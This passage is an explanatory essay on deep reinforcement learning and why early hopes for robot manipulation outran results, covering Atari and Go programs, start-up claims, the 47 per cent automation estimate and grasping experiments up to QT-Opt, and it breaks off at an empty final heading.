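# Deep reinforcement learning and the expectation of robot manual labour: what was forecast, what happened and why

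## Learning by trial and error, and what handling objects demands

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number (the reward), and gradually changes its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network with many layers chooses the actions or estimates how good they are. From 2013 onward the method produced programs that mastered Atari video games and then the board game Go, and many researchers, investors and journalists came to expect robots with working hands within a few years. Walking robots improved quickly, but robots that handle objects took longer, partly because of what the method requires and what touching things involves.

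### The loop and the return

At each step, the robot receives an observation, such as a camera image and the angles of its joints. A rule called the policy turns that observation into an action, such as a small movement of each motor. The action changes the world, and the robot receives a reward and a new observation. This loop runs many times a second, and training changes the policy so that the total reward goes up.

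"Total" needs a definition, because a reward now and a reward in an hour are seldom worth the same to whoever built the robot. The usual choice is the discounted return:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here t is the current time step, Gₜ is the return from that step onward, Rₜ₊₁ is the reward one step later, Rₜ₊₂ is the reward one step after that, and so on. The discount rate, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. Distant rewards keep most of their weight when γ is near 1, but almost nothing beyond the next reward counts when γ is near 0. Because outcomes depend partly on chance, the aim is to maximise the average return.

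A designer might give a robot arm a reward of 1 when it lifts a cup off the table, which ends the attempt, and 0 at every other step. If the arm makes ten decisions a second, γ is 0.99 and the cup comes up after five seconds, on step 50, then the reward follows 49 zeros and the return from the start is 0.99⁴⁹, or about 0.61. Lifting the cup on step 20 gives 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.83. Knocking it over or never moving gives 0. Discounting therefore favours speed, even though the designer gave no instruction to be quick.

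An untrained policy moves more or less at random. Suppose it lifts the cup by luck once in a thousand attempts. Until the first success, a near miss scores the same as a wild swing, so the scores give training no way to improve the policy. If each attempt takes five seconds and someone needs another ten to put the cup back, the first success takes about four hours on average. A computer can run a thousand attempts at a simple video game in far less time, without anyone having to reset the game.

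Even then the algorithm has to work out which of the preceding actions led to the reward. Many algorithms do this by estimating a value for each situation, the average return to expect from there on. Holding the cup firmly then gets nearly as high a value as having lifted it. The designer can also help by giving small rewards along the way, such as one for every step that the gripper spends close to the cup. Researchers call frequent rewards like these dense, and a single reward at the end sparse. Dense rewards give the algorithm something to learn from early in training, but the arm may then collect the most reward by hovering beside the cup and never lifting it.

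Even a small colour image of 100 by 100 pixels holds 30,000 numbers, and no table could list every possible image alongside its best action. Engineers therefore used to write software that reduced the camera image to a few numbers, called features, for the policy to use, such as the position of a cup and the direction its handle points. A deep network instead takes in the raw pixels and outputs motor commands, and training determines which patterns in the image matter.

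Robots learned by reinforcement before deep neural networks were involved. Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, mention earlier work on four-legged walking and helicopter control. They also write that the most notable milestones of deep reinforcement learning came in simulators and games, where a program can gather large amounts of experience. Trial and error on a physical machine is often slow or unsafe, and a simulator usually can't reproduce the real world exactly.

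### Moving the body and moving things

Roboticists distinguish locomotion, in which a robot moves its own body, from manipulation, in which it changes the position or state of objects by touching them. Grasping, inserting and folding are all manipulation. Researchers often study manipulation with fixed cameras and an arm bolted to a table. A robot in a house or a warehouse may have to move its base as well, and Tang and colleagues treat that combination, mobile manipulation, as a separate problem.

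How hard an object is to handle depends largely on whether it is rigid, jointed or soft. A mug is rigid, so six numbers describe where it is, three for position and three for orientation. Scissors, laptops and cupboard doors have joints, and each hinge or slide adds a number. Each joint also limits how the parts can move, so a hand that pulls a door handle in a straight line strains against the hinge. No short list of numbers can describe the shape of a soft object. A towel can crumple in countless ways, most of which hide part of it.

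In their 2019 review *Trends and challenges in robot manipulation*, Billard and Kragic judged that robots handled rigid objects well but were still poor with flexible ones such as fruit, vegetables and clothing, which vary from piece to piece in size, weight and surface. Inserting, cutting and bending were particularly hard because they require an accurate model of how the material deforms. They wrote that no robot of the time could easily wash dishes by hand, button a shirt or peel a potato.

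### Why contact is hard to predict

A cup's motion is easy to calculate when it falls through the air but much harder when it is held between two fingers, even though the textbook laws of contact are short. *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023), a comparison of the physics simulators that roboticists use, sets out three of them. Under the Signorini condition, solid bodies cannot overlap, and they push on each other only while they touch. Coulomb's law limits friction to the force pressing the surfaces together times a friction coefficient, μ. The surfaces slip if holding them still would take more friction than that. Under the maximum dissipation principle, friction during a slide acts in the direction that drains the most energy from the motion.

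A small error in the friction coefficient μ can turn a success into a complete failure, because the change from holding to slipping is abrupt. Suppose two fingers press on a 300-gram cup, which weighs about 2.9 newtons, from opposite sides with 4 newtons each. If μ is 0.5, friction can support 2 × 0.5 × 4 = 4 newtons, and the cup stays up. If the cup is wet and μ falls to 0.2, friction can support only 1.6 newtons, and the cup drops. The camera image may look the same in both cases. Doubling the force would hold the wet cup but might crush a paper one.

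Simulators have to approximate all this, partly because contact takes so much computing time to simulate. *Rapidly computable viscous friction and no-slip rigid contact models* (2015) reports that, for common models of rigid contact, the expected computing time grows with the cube of the number of contact points, so doubling the contacts multiplies the time by eight. It also cites a simulation built for the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US government contest for disaster-response robots. Solving for contact took up to 90% of that simulation's computing time.

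One popular shortcut is to model every contact as a single point. *Experimental Validation of Contact Dynamics for In-Hand Manipulation* (2017) describes this model as "mostly unrealistic" and yet prevalent in robotics. It leaves out the resistance to twisting that a broader contact provides. When a person holds a pen level by one end, between finger and thumb, this resistance from the broad patches of skin keeps the pen from swinging down. Another shortcut is to assume that nothing slips. Researchers often assume this about the feet of legged robots, and it also works for a firm grasp, but not for a task in which the object has to slide, such as drawing a book off a shelf with one fingertip.

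Shortcuts like these contribute to the simulation-to-reality gap, the loss of performance when a policy trained in a simulator runs on a physical robot. *Contact Models in Robotics* reports that some common approximations can severely widen this gap.

Better equations would help, though perhaps only to a limited extent. Pushing an object across a table is one of the simplest forms of manipulation, but its results still vary. *Let's Push Things Forward* (2019), a survey of research on robot pushing, describes a dataset by Yu and colleagues with more than a million samples of positions and forces. They varied the surface material, the shape of the object, the point of contact, and the direction, speed and acceleration of the push, and used the recordings to characterise how much friction varies. The variation was large enough to be worth modelling. In *A probabilistic data-driven model for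 planar pushing* (2017), Bauzá and Rodriguez trained a model on the same data to predict the spread of outcomes as well as the most likely one. A robot that plans only for the average push will therefore sometimes miss, and it has to detect and correct the error.

Contact is also hard to detect. The hand tends to cover the part of the object that it touches, so a camera cannot see the surface that matters most. People rely on touch at that point, but the most common robot hand in 2019 was still a gripper with two parallel jaws and usually no extra sensors. Billard and Kragic compare this to picking things up with a numb thumb and index finger. Force sensors at the fingertips measure force very accurately, but they do not easily show where on the finger the contact is. Rigid fingers also leave little room for error. They may push the object aside if the robot has misjudged its position, or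 crush it if they apply too much force.

### What factory robots could already do

Industry had avoided most of these difficulties long before 2013. The first robot arms date from the 1960s, and the conventional industrial arm repeats a motion that an engineer has programmed. The shape, material and weight of each part are known in advance, and the part arrives in the same place every time. In *The Universal Robot*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1991) listed spray painting, spot welding and electronics assembly among the few profitable uses for machines that then cost as much as a house. Cameras gradually reduced the need for exact placement. By the time of Billard and Kragic's review, arms could adjust their path to fetch parts that people had dropped on a conveyor belt, as long as the camera had a full view of the parts.

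The skill in such a factory is largely in the preparation. Engineers choose a gripper to suit the part, fix the part's position and put up a fence to keep people away, so the contact between gripper and part is largely predictable. When the product changes, someone has to redo much of this work. Nobody prepares a sink full of dishes this way, and people hoped that deep reinforcement learning would let a robot learn to handle the dishes anyway.

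Moravec had reason to think that this would be harder than winning games. Looking back on the early decades of artificial intelligence, he concluded that "reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting", now known as Moravec's paradox. His evidence came from the early 1970s, when researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and arms to their computers. Programs for pure reasoning performed about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs needed hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. By 1991 his university, Carnegie Mellon, had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level as long as someone typed in the moves, but the only machine available for moving the pieces was complex and unreliable.

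Moravec's explanation was that animals have had hundreds of millions of years to get good at seeing and moving, while abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, so people find the old skills effortless and underestimate how hard they are. He also estimated, by rough extrapolation from the circuitry of the retina, that the average computer of 1991 was about a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic and about a million times less capable at perception and movement. Arvind Narayanan, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, objects that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks.

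Moravec nevertheless expected that between 2010 and 2020 robots would learn from "pleasure" and "pain" signals, which is essentially reinforcement learning. His example was a kitchen robot that keeps banging its elbow while chopping beef and gradually learns to use its other hand.

### Four meanings of "can"

A claim that a robot can fold a towel may mean only that it has done so once. A staged demonstration, which is a public showing or video under conditions the makers chose, may show no more than that. Moravec was already complaining about this in 1991, when he wrote that expert systems, neural nets and fuzzy logic had each produced some simple showcase demonstrations and then bogged down on real problems.

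To say that a robot does the task reliably is a much stronger claim, and it takes many trials to support. Twenty successes in a row are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of nearly 14%. Reliability also falls as jobs get longer. If a job has ten steps and each independently succeeds 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds about 60% of the time.

A robot may also work reliably with one set of towels, on one bench and under one lamp, but fail in another house. Tang and colleagues therefore grade published work by the conditions in which it was demonstrated. Level 0 is simulation only, Levels 1 and 2 cover limited and diverse laboratory conditions, Levels 3 and 4 cover confined and diverse real-world conditions, and Level 5 is deployment in commercial products. They acknowledge that the grading is partly subjective, since many papers describe only one real-world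 trial.

A robot also has to be worth its price. Suppose it picks 600 items an hour and fails on 2% of them, and each failure needs an intervention, meaning that a person has to correct, restart or take over from the robot. If each intervention takes two minutes, the twelve interventions take up 24 minutes of a person's time every hour. If a person working alone could pick the same 600 items in an hour, the robot saves at most 36 minutes of labour, and the value of that labour has to cover the robot's purchase, maintenance and electricity. Even reaching Level 5 does not show that it does, because a company can sell a product at a loss.

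## From Atari and Go to the expectation of working robots, 2013–2018

In December 2013 DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company in London, showed a program that had taught itself to play seven video games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1980s. Over the next four years the company's programs also beat the best human players of Go. Neither result involved a robot, so expecting similar success with a robot arm was an inference. The strength of that inference depends on how the programs learned and on what the games provided ready-made.

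### How the Atari player learned

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) described a program called a deep Q-network, or DQN. At each decision, the program received the last four frames of video, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, with no description of the objects on the screen. It then picked one of between 4 and 18 joystick actions, depending on the game. The reward was the change in the game's score, so the researchers didn't have to design one.

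For every available action, the network outputs a number called a Q-value. This is an estimate of the discounted return that the program will collect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. A program that knew the true Q-values could simply pick the action with the highest one. An untrained network's numbers are meaningless, though, and nobody can supply the correct ones. DQN gets around this by comparing each estimate with a slightly better-informed one from a step later. After every action it computes a target:

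y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, γ is the discount rate, s′ is the new situation, and "max" takes the highest Q-value among the actions a′ available there. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between y and the earlier estimate.

Suppose that γ is 0.99 and the program moves the paddle left in Breakout, a game of knocking bricks out of a wall with a ball. The move scores nothing, and the network rates the best next action at 5. The target is 0 + 0.99 × 5, or 4.95. If the network had rated the move at 4, its estimate was too low, and training raises it a little. Points scored in the game enter the target through r, and over many updates they also affect the estimates for the earlier moves that led to them. The program also has to try actions it does not yet rate highly. At the start of training it acted entirely at random, and over the first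 million frames the share of random actions fell to one in ten.

Earlier attempts to combine this kind of learning with neural networks had often been unstable, partly because successive frames of a game are nearly identical and partly because the program's current behaviour determines what it sees next. If it favours moving left, most of its new experience comes from the left of the screen, and its errors can reinforce themselves. Mnih and colleagues dealt with both problems through experience replay. The program stored its most recent million frames of play, along with its actions and the rewards that followed, and trained on small batches drawn at random from this memory. A single experience could also contribute to many updates. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) report in *From Pixels to Actions* that performance deteriorated severely when DeepMind switched replay off in a later version of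 the program.

Training ran for 10 million frames. At the console's 60 frames a second, that is about two days of continuous play. The program usually acted on only every fourth frame, so if the count leaves out the skipped frames, the total is nearly eight days. The settings were the same for all seven games, except that in Space Invaders the program had to act on every third frame, because the blinking lasers were invisible on every fourth.

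The table gives the average scores that Mnih and colleagues reported. The human figure is an expert player's median score after about two hours of playing each game. The last column applies a formula DeepMind used in 2015, which sets random play at 0% and the human score at 100%.

| Game | Random play | DQN | Human expert | DQN on the 0–100% scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
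| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

DQN beat the human expert at three games and fell far below human level at another three. Mnih and colleagues attributed the poor results to the need for a strategy that extends over a long time. This is a reason for caution about robots, since most household jobs are long and produce a reward only at the end.

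The version that made DeepMind famous appeared in *Nature* in February 2015 and covered 49 Atari games. According to Kumaran and Hassabis, it outperformed earlier machine-learning methods in 43 of them, and in more than half it exceeded 75% of a professional games tester's level. In Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball destroyed the bricks from behind. The same learning procedure was used for every game, but a separate network had to learn each one from scratch, which took 12 to 14 days on a graphics processor. A few games remained difficult for years. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, dates a success across 57 Atari games to 2020.

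### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

A Go player has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, which makes far too many combinations to check. AlphaGo used neural networks to narrow the search. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human expert's next move. It was right 57% of the time on positions it had not seen. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning, in which it played against earlier copies of itself with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every step before the end. After this training, it won more than 80% of its games against the version that only imitated people. A second network learned from these games to predict the winner from a position.

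During a match, AlphaGo simulated possible continuations, using one network to suggest moves and the other to help evaluate the resulting positions. It won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. Silver and colleagues describe the win over Fan as "previously thought to be at least a decade away". In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world.

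AlphaGo's search worked better when the network that suggested moves had only imitated people than when it had been improved by reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues presume the reason is that people consider a more varied range of promising moves. AlphaGo was therefore poor evidence that a machine could do without human experts.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in October 2017 with *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, was much better evidence. The program was given only the rules. It used search to choose its moves, then trained a single network to predict both the moves that the search would choose and the eventual winner. Each improvement in the network made the next round of search stronger. After three days and about five million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without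 help from humans* (2017) quotes a commentary by the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who wrote that systems based on reinforcement learning "can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise". Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended a similar method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and described it as "fully generic".

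### Why an arm seemed to be next

Like DQN, a robot with a camera receives pixels and has to output actions. DQN had learned to play 49 Atari games without anyone describing the objects in them, so the same procedure might also work for handling cups and towels. People would only have to score the result, which is much easier than explaining how to fold a towel. AlphaGo Zero then seemed to remove the last need for a human expert.

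Recent experience also counted against sceptics who said dexterity was out of reach for robots. Computers had beaten top human players at Go about ten years earlier than expected. Self-driving cars also seemed to have arrived early. The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had argued in 2004 that a left turn against oncoming traffic involved too many factors for anyone to write down the rules, but in 2010 Google announced that it had modified several Toyotas to drive themselves.

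An older precedent gave reasons for both doubt and optimism about whether success in one domain would carry over to others. TD-Gammon, a program of the 1990s, had reached a superhuman level at backgammon through reinforcement learning and a small neural network. Mnih and colleagues recount that attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers went less well, and many researchers came to believe that backgammon was a special case. The approach did succeed at Go two decades later, so those who had dismissed it were wrong about that game.

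A robot arm lacks things that the game programs relied on, which weakens the inference from games to robots. AlphaGo Zero played five million games in three days. A robot that tried one grasp every ten seconds, day and night, would need about nineteen months to make as many attempts, even if nobody ever had to put the object back. AlphaGo's search also relies on the rules of Go to determine exactly which position follows each move, but the result of contact between objects is far less predictable.

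Another limitation is that DQN picks an action by comparing the Q-values of all possible actions, which is easy with 18 joystick actions. An arm with seven joints, each limited to ten speeds, has ten million possible actions at every step. This ruled out using DQN unchanged on an arm, but it did not rule out deep reinforcement learning for robots, because researchers had other algorithms for continuous movement.

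All of this was public at the time. Derik Pridmore had founded a company to put deep reinforcement learning into factories. In *A Supercharged System to Teach Robots New Tricks in Little Time*, an MIT Technology Review article on the company's launch in December 2015, he said that teaching a robot to pick up a cup from scratch with the basic method "would literally take a year or more". He thought his company had a way around this.

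### What people claimed

People drew conclusions of very different strengths. The weakest was that deep reinforcement learning was a promising research tool. A stronger one was that it would soon make factory robots quicker to set up and better at coping with variation. The strongest was that machines would take over most manual work, including work in places that nobody had prepared for them. Evidence against the strongest conclusion may not count against the other two.

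DeepMind's public statements about its game-playing programs were mostly the weakest kind of forecast about robots. Kumaran and Hassabis boldly called DQN the first demonstration of a "general purpose learning agent", but the uses they hoped for were an app that could plan a backpacking trip and discoveries in fields such as climate science and genomics. When AlphaGo Zero came out, Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, said that the method was "good enough to make some real progress on some real problems". The near-term examples in *Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go*, a *Nature* news report, are protein folding and materials research, neither of which requires a robot hand.

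Pridmore went much further. His San Francisco start-up, Osaro, launched with $3.3 million and a plan to take deep reinforcement learning "out of research labs and into production", as Fortune (2015) put it. Its backers included Peter Thiel and Jerry Yang, and VentureBeat's *Artificial intelligence startup Osaro raises $3.3M* also lists Sean Parker. According to Osaro, Pridmore had earlier worked at Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, where he drove its investment in DeepMind, the company behind the Atari work. Google had since bought DeepMind for a reported $400 million, which gave investors looking for the next DeepMind a reason to listen to him.

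Osaro first promised to make assembly-line robots quicker to reprogram. The work could take highly paid specialists weeks, but Pridmore told MIT Technology Review that Osaro could cut this to around a week, and that its robots would tolerate uneven parts and changing light. The company planned to test its software in a simulator, then launch with robot manufacturers and their customers in 2017. It also claimed that its software learned games 100 times as fast as DeepMind's program, although it had not published its research. In the longer term, Pridmore imagined giving a robot three buckets of parts, showing it a finished product and telling it to make something similar. MIT Technology Review cautioned that this was still some way off.

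Pridmore sounded no less confident in March 2016. When New (2016), in *5 Q's for Derik Pridmore, President of Osaro*, asked why the company had started with industry, he said that he was "extremely optimistic about the power of AI to solve problems now". He said a factory fully reliant on learning machines would be "incredibly safe, efficient, and cheap", with people setting the high-level goals. He expected the same technology to open up construction and the household to automation, and said some workers would need retraining. This is close to the strongest version of the claim, but he gave a date only for the first deployment with robot makers, and Osaro was still looking at possible uses with potential partners.

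In November 2017, Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley professor known for training robots through practice, founded Embodied Intelligence, later renamed Covariant, with several colleagues from Berkeley and OpenAI, the San Francisco research company. Robotics & Automation News' *Berkeley spin-off Embodied Intelligence raises $7 million to build 'teachable' robots* reports that the company wanted to enable anyone to teach a robot new skills. Vision Systems Design's *Artificial intelligence company aims to teach robots through virtual reality guidance* quotes Abbeel's promise of "an AI layer that can be added to any existing robot". The company wanted robots to handle soft objects, assemble components and pick items out of clutter, the tasks conventional robots were worst at. In a statement carried by R&D World, Abbeel said its engineers would write the learning software once and then "simply provide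 new data" for each new skill. Teaching a robot would take a day instead of weeks or months.

That claim is about set-up time and range of skills, and as stated it is more ambitious than Osaro's claim of a week. It doesn't cover how often the robot would succeed or whether it would earn back its price. MIT Technology Review's *These AI Hotshots Plan to Reboot Manufacturing by Jumping Inside Robots* said the impact on manufacturing could be huge if the start-up achieved some of its aims.

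Both companies had already given up part of the argument from games, because both started from human examples. Osaro's program watched a person play several rounds before practising by itself. Embodied Intelligence relied on teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely. Someone wearing a virtual-reality headset would steer the robot through the task, the recordings would train a neural network, and reinforcement learning would refine the result. Within weeks of the victory of AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without any human games, one of the leading researchers in robot learning was founding a company that relied on human examples, presumably because he knew how difficult trial and error was on a physical arm.

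The investments do not necessarily mean that investors expected robot learning to succeed. Osaro's $3.3 million and Embodied Intelligence's $7 million were seed rounds, the first small sums that a start-up raises, and investors at that stage expect most of their companies to fail. An investor who thought robot learning had a one in ten chance of transforming manufacturing could sensibly have joined either round. The founders were trying to attract money, staff and customers, so they had good reason to describe the best case.

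Experts' reservations at the time were mostly about how to achieve working robots. Pridmore told New that there would always be some more complex motion for which it was infeasible to train many robots for many hours, as a Google team had recently done for grasping. He offered this as a reason to buy Osaro's faster method. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called Osaro's approach "tantalizing", which was praise rather than a forecast. Abbeel, two years before he founded his own company, agreed that learning from people was the intuitive way to speed things up, but warned that it was challenging to build a system that could learn in many different ways. One study doubted manipulation more directly, although it is better known for predicting the opposite.

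### The 47 per cent estimate

In September 2013, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated in *The Future of Employment* that about 47% of US employment was at risk of "computerisation", meaning automation by computer-controlled equipment. Carl Benedikt Frey studied technology and work at Oxford, and Michael Osborne was an engineer there. Their paper came out three months before DeepMind's Atari results, so it could not have relied on them. They used driverless cars as a prominent example of recent progress and argued that truck driving would soon be automated.

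Frey and Osborne used a US government database that describes what each occupation requires, with ratings for traits such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. Osborne explains in a set of slides that he and Frey labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. A statistical classifier then learned how the labels related to the ratings and gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation. The 47% is the share of workers in the occupations classified as high-risk. It depends heavily on the 70 hand labels, because if the labellers were too optimistic about automating some kind of work, the classifier would overestimate the probability of automation for every similar job.

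Frey and Osborne also stated that they were estimating technical capability. They counted the jobs at risk "should these technologies materialise" and acknowledged that they could not fully capture the other factors in a decision to automate. Their figure is therefore not a forecast of how many people would lose their jobs by a given year.

emptywheel's *The Future of Work Part 4* (2017) points out that the study names three bottlenecks to automation, with perception and manipulation first, ahead of creative and social intelligence. A sketch in Osborne's slides shows the chance of automation falling as a job demands more perception and manipulation, from the telemarketer through the boilermaker to the surgeon. In slides for another talk, Osborne writes that manipulation in unstructured environments "is difficult to automate".

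A headline that gives only the percentage leaves out all of this. About four years after the study, the software company AltexSoft complained on its blog that reporters often failed to explain what was behind the number, although its own post opened with the sound of robots marching to take the reader's job. One company blog is weak evidence about the press in general, but it shows how the estimate was repeated, with a share of jobs, a period of a couple of decades and the image of a robot.

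Frey and Osborne were not sceptics about automating manual work, however. Their sketch for social intelligence puts the job of dishwasher at the easily automated end because it requires little social intelligence, even though washing up by hand requires a good deal of physical manipulation. Long Finance's *Future of Employment Presentation Slides*, which present the study, allow that some construction, truck-loading and shelf-stacking tasks may be automated. They also predict that warehouses, hospitals and airports will probably have automated workers long before homes or offices do.

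## Training real robot arms by trial and error, 2015–2023

While Osaro and Embodied Intelligence were looking for money and customers, researchers at Berkeley and Google were training physical arms through practice. Sergey Levine, who worked at both places, took part in five of these experiments between 2015 and 2023. In the earliest, one robot screwed caps onto bottles, and in the last, a fleet sorted rubbish in offices. Success rates were often high, but a robot labourer would need many skills, so the amount of practice and human help each skill required matters as much as the success rate.

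### Four tasks at Berkeley

In *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (2015), Levine, Finn and colleagues trained a PR2, a two-armed research robot, to hang a coat hanger on a rack, put a block into a shape-sorting cube, fit the claw of a toy hammer under a nail and screw a cap onto a bottle. Their network took in the camera image and the arm's joint angles, and output the turning force for each of the arm's seven joints. The team included Pieter Abbeel, who later founded Embodied Intelligence.

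Learning all of this by trial and error alone would have taken far too many attempts, so the team split the problem. The robot learned a simple controller by reinforcement for each of several target positions. These controllers did not need a camera, because the robot usually held the target, such as the bottle, in its left hand, and the software could calculate the target's exact position from that arm's joint angles. The network then learned to produce the same movements from the camera image, without being given the position. This was supervised learning, or training on examples that come with the right answer. Training alternated between the controllers and the network until they behaved alike.

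Each attempt lasted five seconds. The bottle cap, the slowest task to learn, needed only 24 minutes of attempts, but computation and preparation brought the total for each task to three or four hours. The percentages below are success rates, with the number of test trials in brackets.

| Task | Practice attempts | Positions used in training | New positions | Changed or cluttered scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
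| Coat hanger | 156 | 100% (18) | 100% (24) | 100% (18) |
| Shape-sorting cube | 171 | 96% (27) | 92% (36) | 88% (40) |
| Toy hammer | 240 | 91% (45) | 87% (60) | 78% (60) |
| Bottle cap | 288 | 89% (27) | 83% (12) | 63% (40) |

The experiment supported one part of the argument from games, that a network can find its own features in the pixels. When the team trained a network only to locate the target and passed that position to the controller, the robot never got the block into the cube. The estimated position was off by about a centimetre, but many tasks allowed errors of only a few millimetres. Training vision and movement together largely solved this problem.

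The robot had learned only narrow skills, though. It was tested on the same objects it had trained with, and the targets moved by only 10 to 20 centimetres in each direction. Levine and colleagues report that the policies did poorly when the background changed drastically or when clutter touched the object. Training also required the exact position of everything relevant, which is easy to get for a bottle in the robot's other hand and hard for an object that rolls around.

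### Google's room of arms

A robot that has to handle unfamiliar objects needs practice on many different ones. For *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (2016), Levine, Pastor and colleagues at Google ran between 6 and 14 arms at a time for two months and collected more than 800,000 grasp attempts. Pridmore thought nobody could repeat this kind of effort for every motion.

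Grasping suited trial and error unusually well. Because the bin was full of objects, even random movements picked something up 10–30% of the time, depending on the objects. The robots could also detect success automatically. If the gripper stopped before its fingers met, it was probably holding something. To detect thin objects, the robot also dropped whatever it held and compared photographs of the bin from before and after the drop. This returned the object to the bin for another attempt. People only had to switch the system on and change the objects from time to time.

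Although the arms learned from their own attempts, most of the learning was supervised prediction. The network learned from the recorded outcomes to estimate, given a camera image and a proposed movement, the probability that closing the gripper at the end of that movement would produce a successful grasp. A separate routine used these estimates to choose each movement. It sampled 64 possible movements, kept the best six, sampled more like them, and after three rounds sent the best one to the arm. The researchers wrote fixed rules for when to close the gripper and when to lift it clear.

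Levine and colleagues explain that their method is close to reinforcement learning. If the arm makes one movement and then closes its gripper, the predicted probability of success is a Q-value, and collecting more attempts with the improved network and retraining is a form of Q-learning. For longer sequences, the method treats a path through several points as equivalent to a straight move to the last one. This assumption is wrong whenever the hand knocks something on the way, so the network could not learn to push an object somewhere more convenient before picking it up.

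The team tested the arms on new objects, including staplers, sticky notes and translucent items. In 100 attempts, with each object going back into the bin, the system failed 20% of the time, compared with 35% for a conventional system the researchers had engineered by hand. When the arms had to empty a bin over 30 attempts, the failure rate was 17.5%.

Networks trained on more grasp attempts failed less often in the bin-emptying test. The failure rate was 47.5% with roughly the first eighth of the attempts, 37% with the first quarter, 25% with the first half and 17.5% with the full dataset. Some of this improvement may be due to better data rather than more data, because later attempts were longer and succeeded more often. The robots practised only over flat surfaces, and Levine and colleagues thought the system was unlikely to cope with shelves or a very different gripper.

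### How QT-Opt works

In *QT-Opt* (2018), Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues at Google treated grasping as a full reinforcement learning problem. They used seven arms made by the German company KUKA, each with a two-fingered gripper and one over-the-shoulder colour camera. The arms made 580,000 attempts on about 1,000 objects in about 800 robot-hours. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the arm ended it holding something above a set height and 0 otherwise, with a penalty of 0.05 for every step before the end.

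QT-Opt scores actions with Q-values, as the Atari player did, but it scores only a sample of the possible actions. An action is a small shift of the gripper in any direction, a turn, a command to open or close, or a decision to stop. The program scores 64 random actions, keeps the best six, and scores another 64 drawn from around those six. It usually finds a good action this way after 128 scores instead of millions, though it can miss the best one.

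The scores come from the same kind of target as before, the immediate reward plus the discounted score of the best next action. Suppose the arm nudges a block away from the wall of the bin. This lifts nothing, and the immediate reward is −0.05. If the best action from the new position scores 0.8 and the discount rate is 0.9, the target for the nudge is −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.67. The nudge gets a high score because it makes a later grasp likely, which the 2016 network had no way to take into account.

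This calculation may select the action whose score is most overestimated instead of the best next action. The network has to estimate scores for movements that the arm has seldom tried, and some of these estimates will be far too high. QT-Opt therefore scores the chosen action with two older copies of the network and uses the lower score. In a comparison on the physical arms, this raised the success rate from 63% to 81%.

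#### Reusing old attempts

A stored step consists of an image, the action, the next image and the reward. This record stays accurate even if a clumsy early policy chose the action. Only the score of the best next action goes out of date, so the computers kept drawing old steps from storage, as in the Atari work, and recalculating their targets with a more recent network. Kalashnikov and colleagues kept four months of attempts from several separate experiments, and could use them to test a new design without running the robots.

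However, the old attempts used for training have to be varied. To get started, the researchers wrote a simple script that lowered the gripper at a random spot, closed it and raised it again, which worked 15–30% of the time. In a simulator, a policy trained on 300,000 steps from such a script succeeded 20% of the time. Training on the same number of steps from a half-trained policy produced a success rate of 37%, and training on an even mixture of the two produced 86%. The script made the same movements almost regardless of what was in front of it, so its records seldom showed the results of doing anything else.

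On the physical arms, a policy trained only on the stored attempts succeeded 87% of the time. After further training that included 28,000 fresh attempts, it succeeded 96% of the time. Fresh attempts are especially useful because the arm tries the movements that its network scores too highly, and the failures lower those scores.

#### Correcting errors during the grasp

Many grasping systems use open-loop control. They take one image of the bin, choose a spot and move there without checking again, so a small error in the camera's position or an object that rolls can ruin the attempt. QT-Opt uses closed-loop control. It takes a new image before each of up to 20 steps and uses it to choose its next movement. If the object slips, the arm can open its gripper and try again.

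The 2016 experiment provides the cleanest measure of how much closed-loop control helps. The closed-loop version failed 20% of the time, while an open-loop version with the same network design and training data failed 43% of the time. But closed-loop control did not guarantee good recovery. When researchers pushed a tennis ball away just as the gripper was about to take it, QT-Opt recovered and grasped it in 28 of 38 attempts, while the 2016 method did so in 4 of 25. This is probably because QT-Opt had trained for the success of the whole attempt. QT-Opt also knocked over a ketchup bottle to make it easier to pick up, and broke a block puzzle apart to get at the pieces, although nobody had programmed it to do either.

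#### What 96% means

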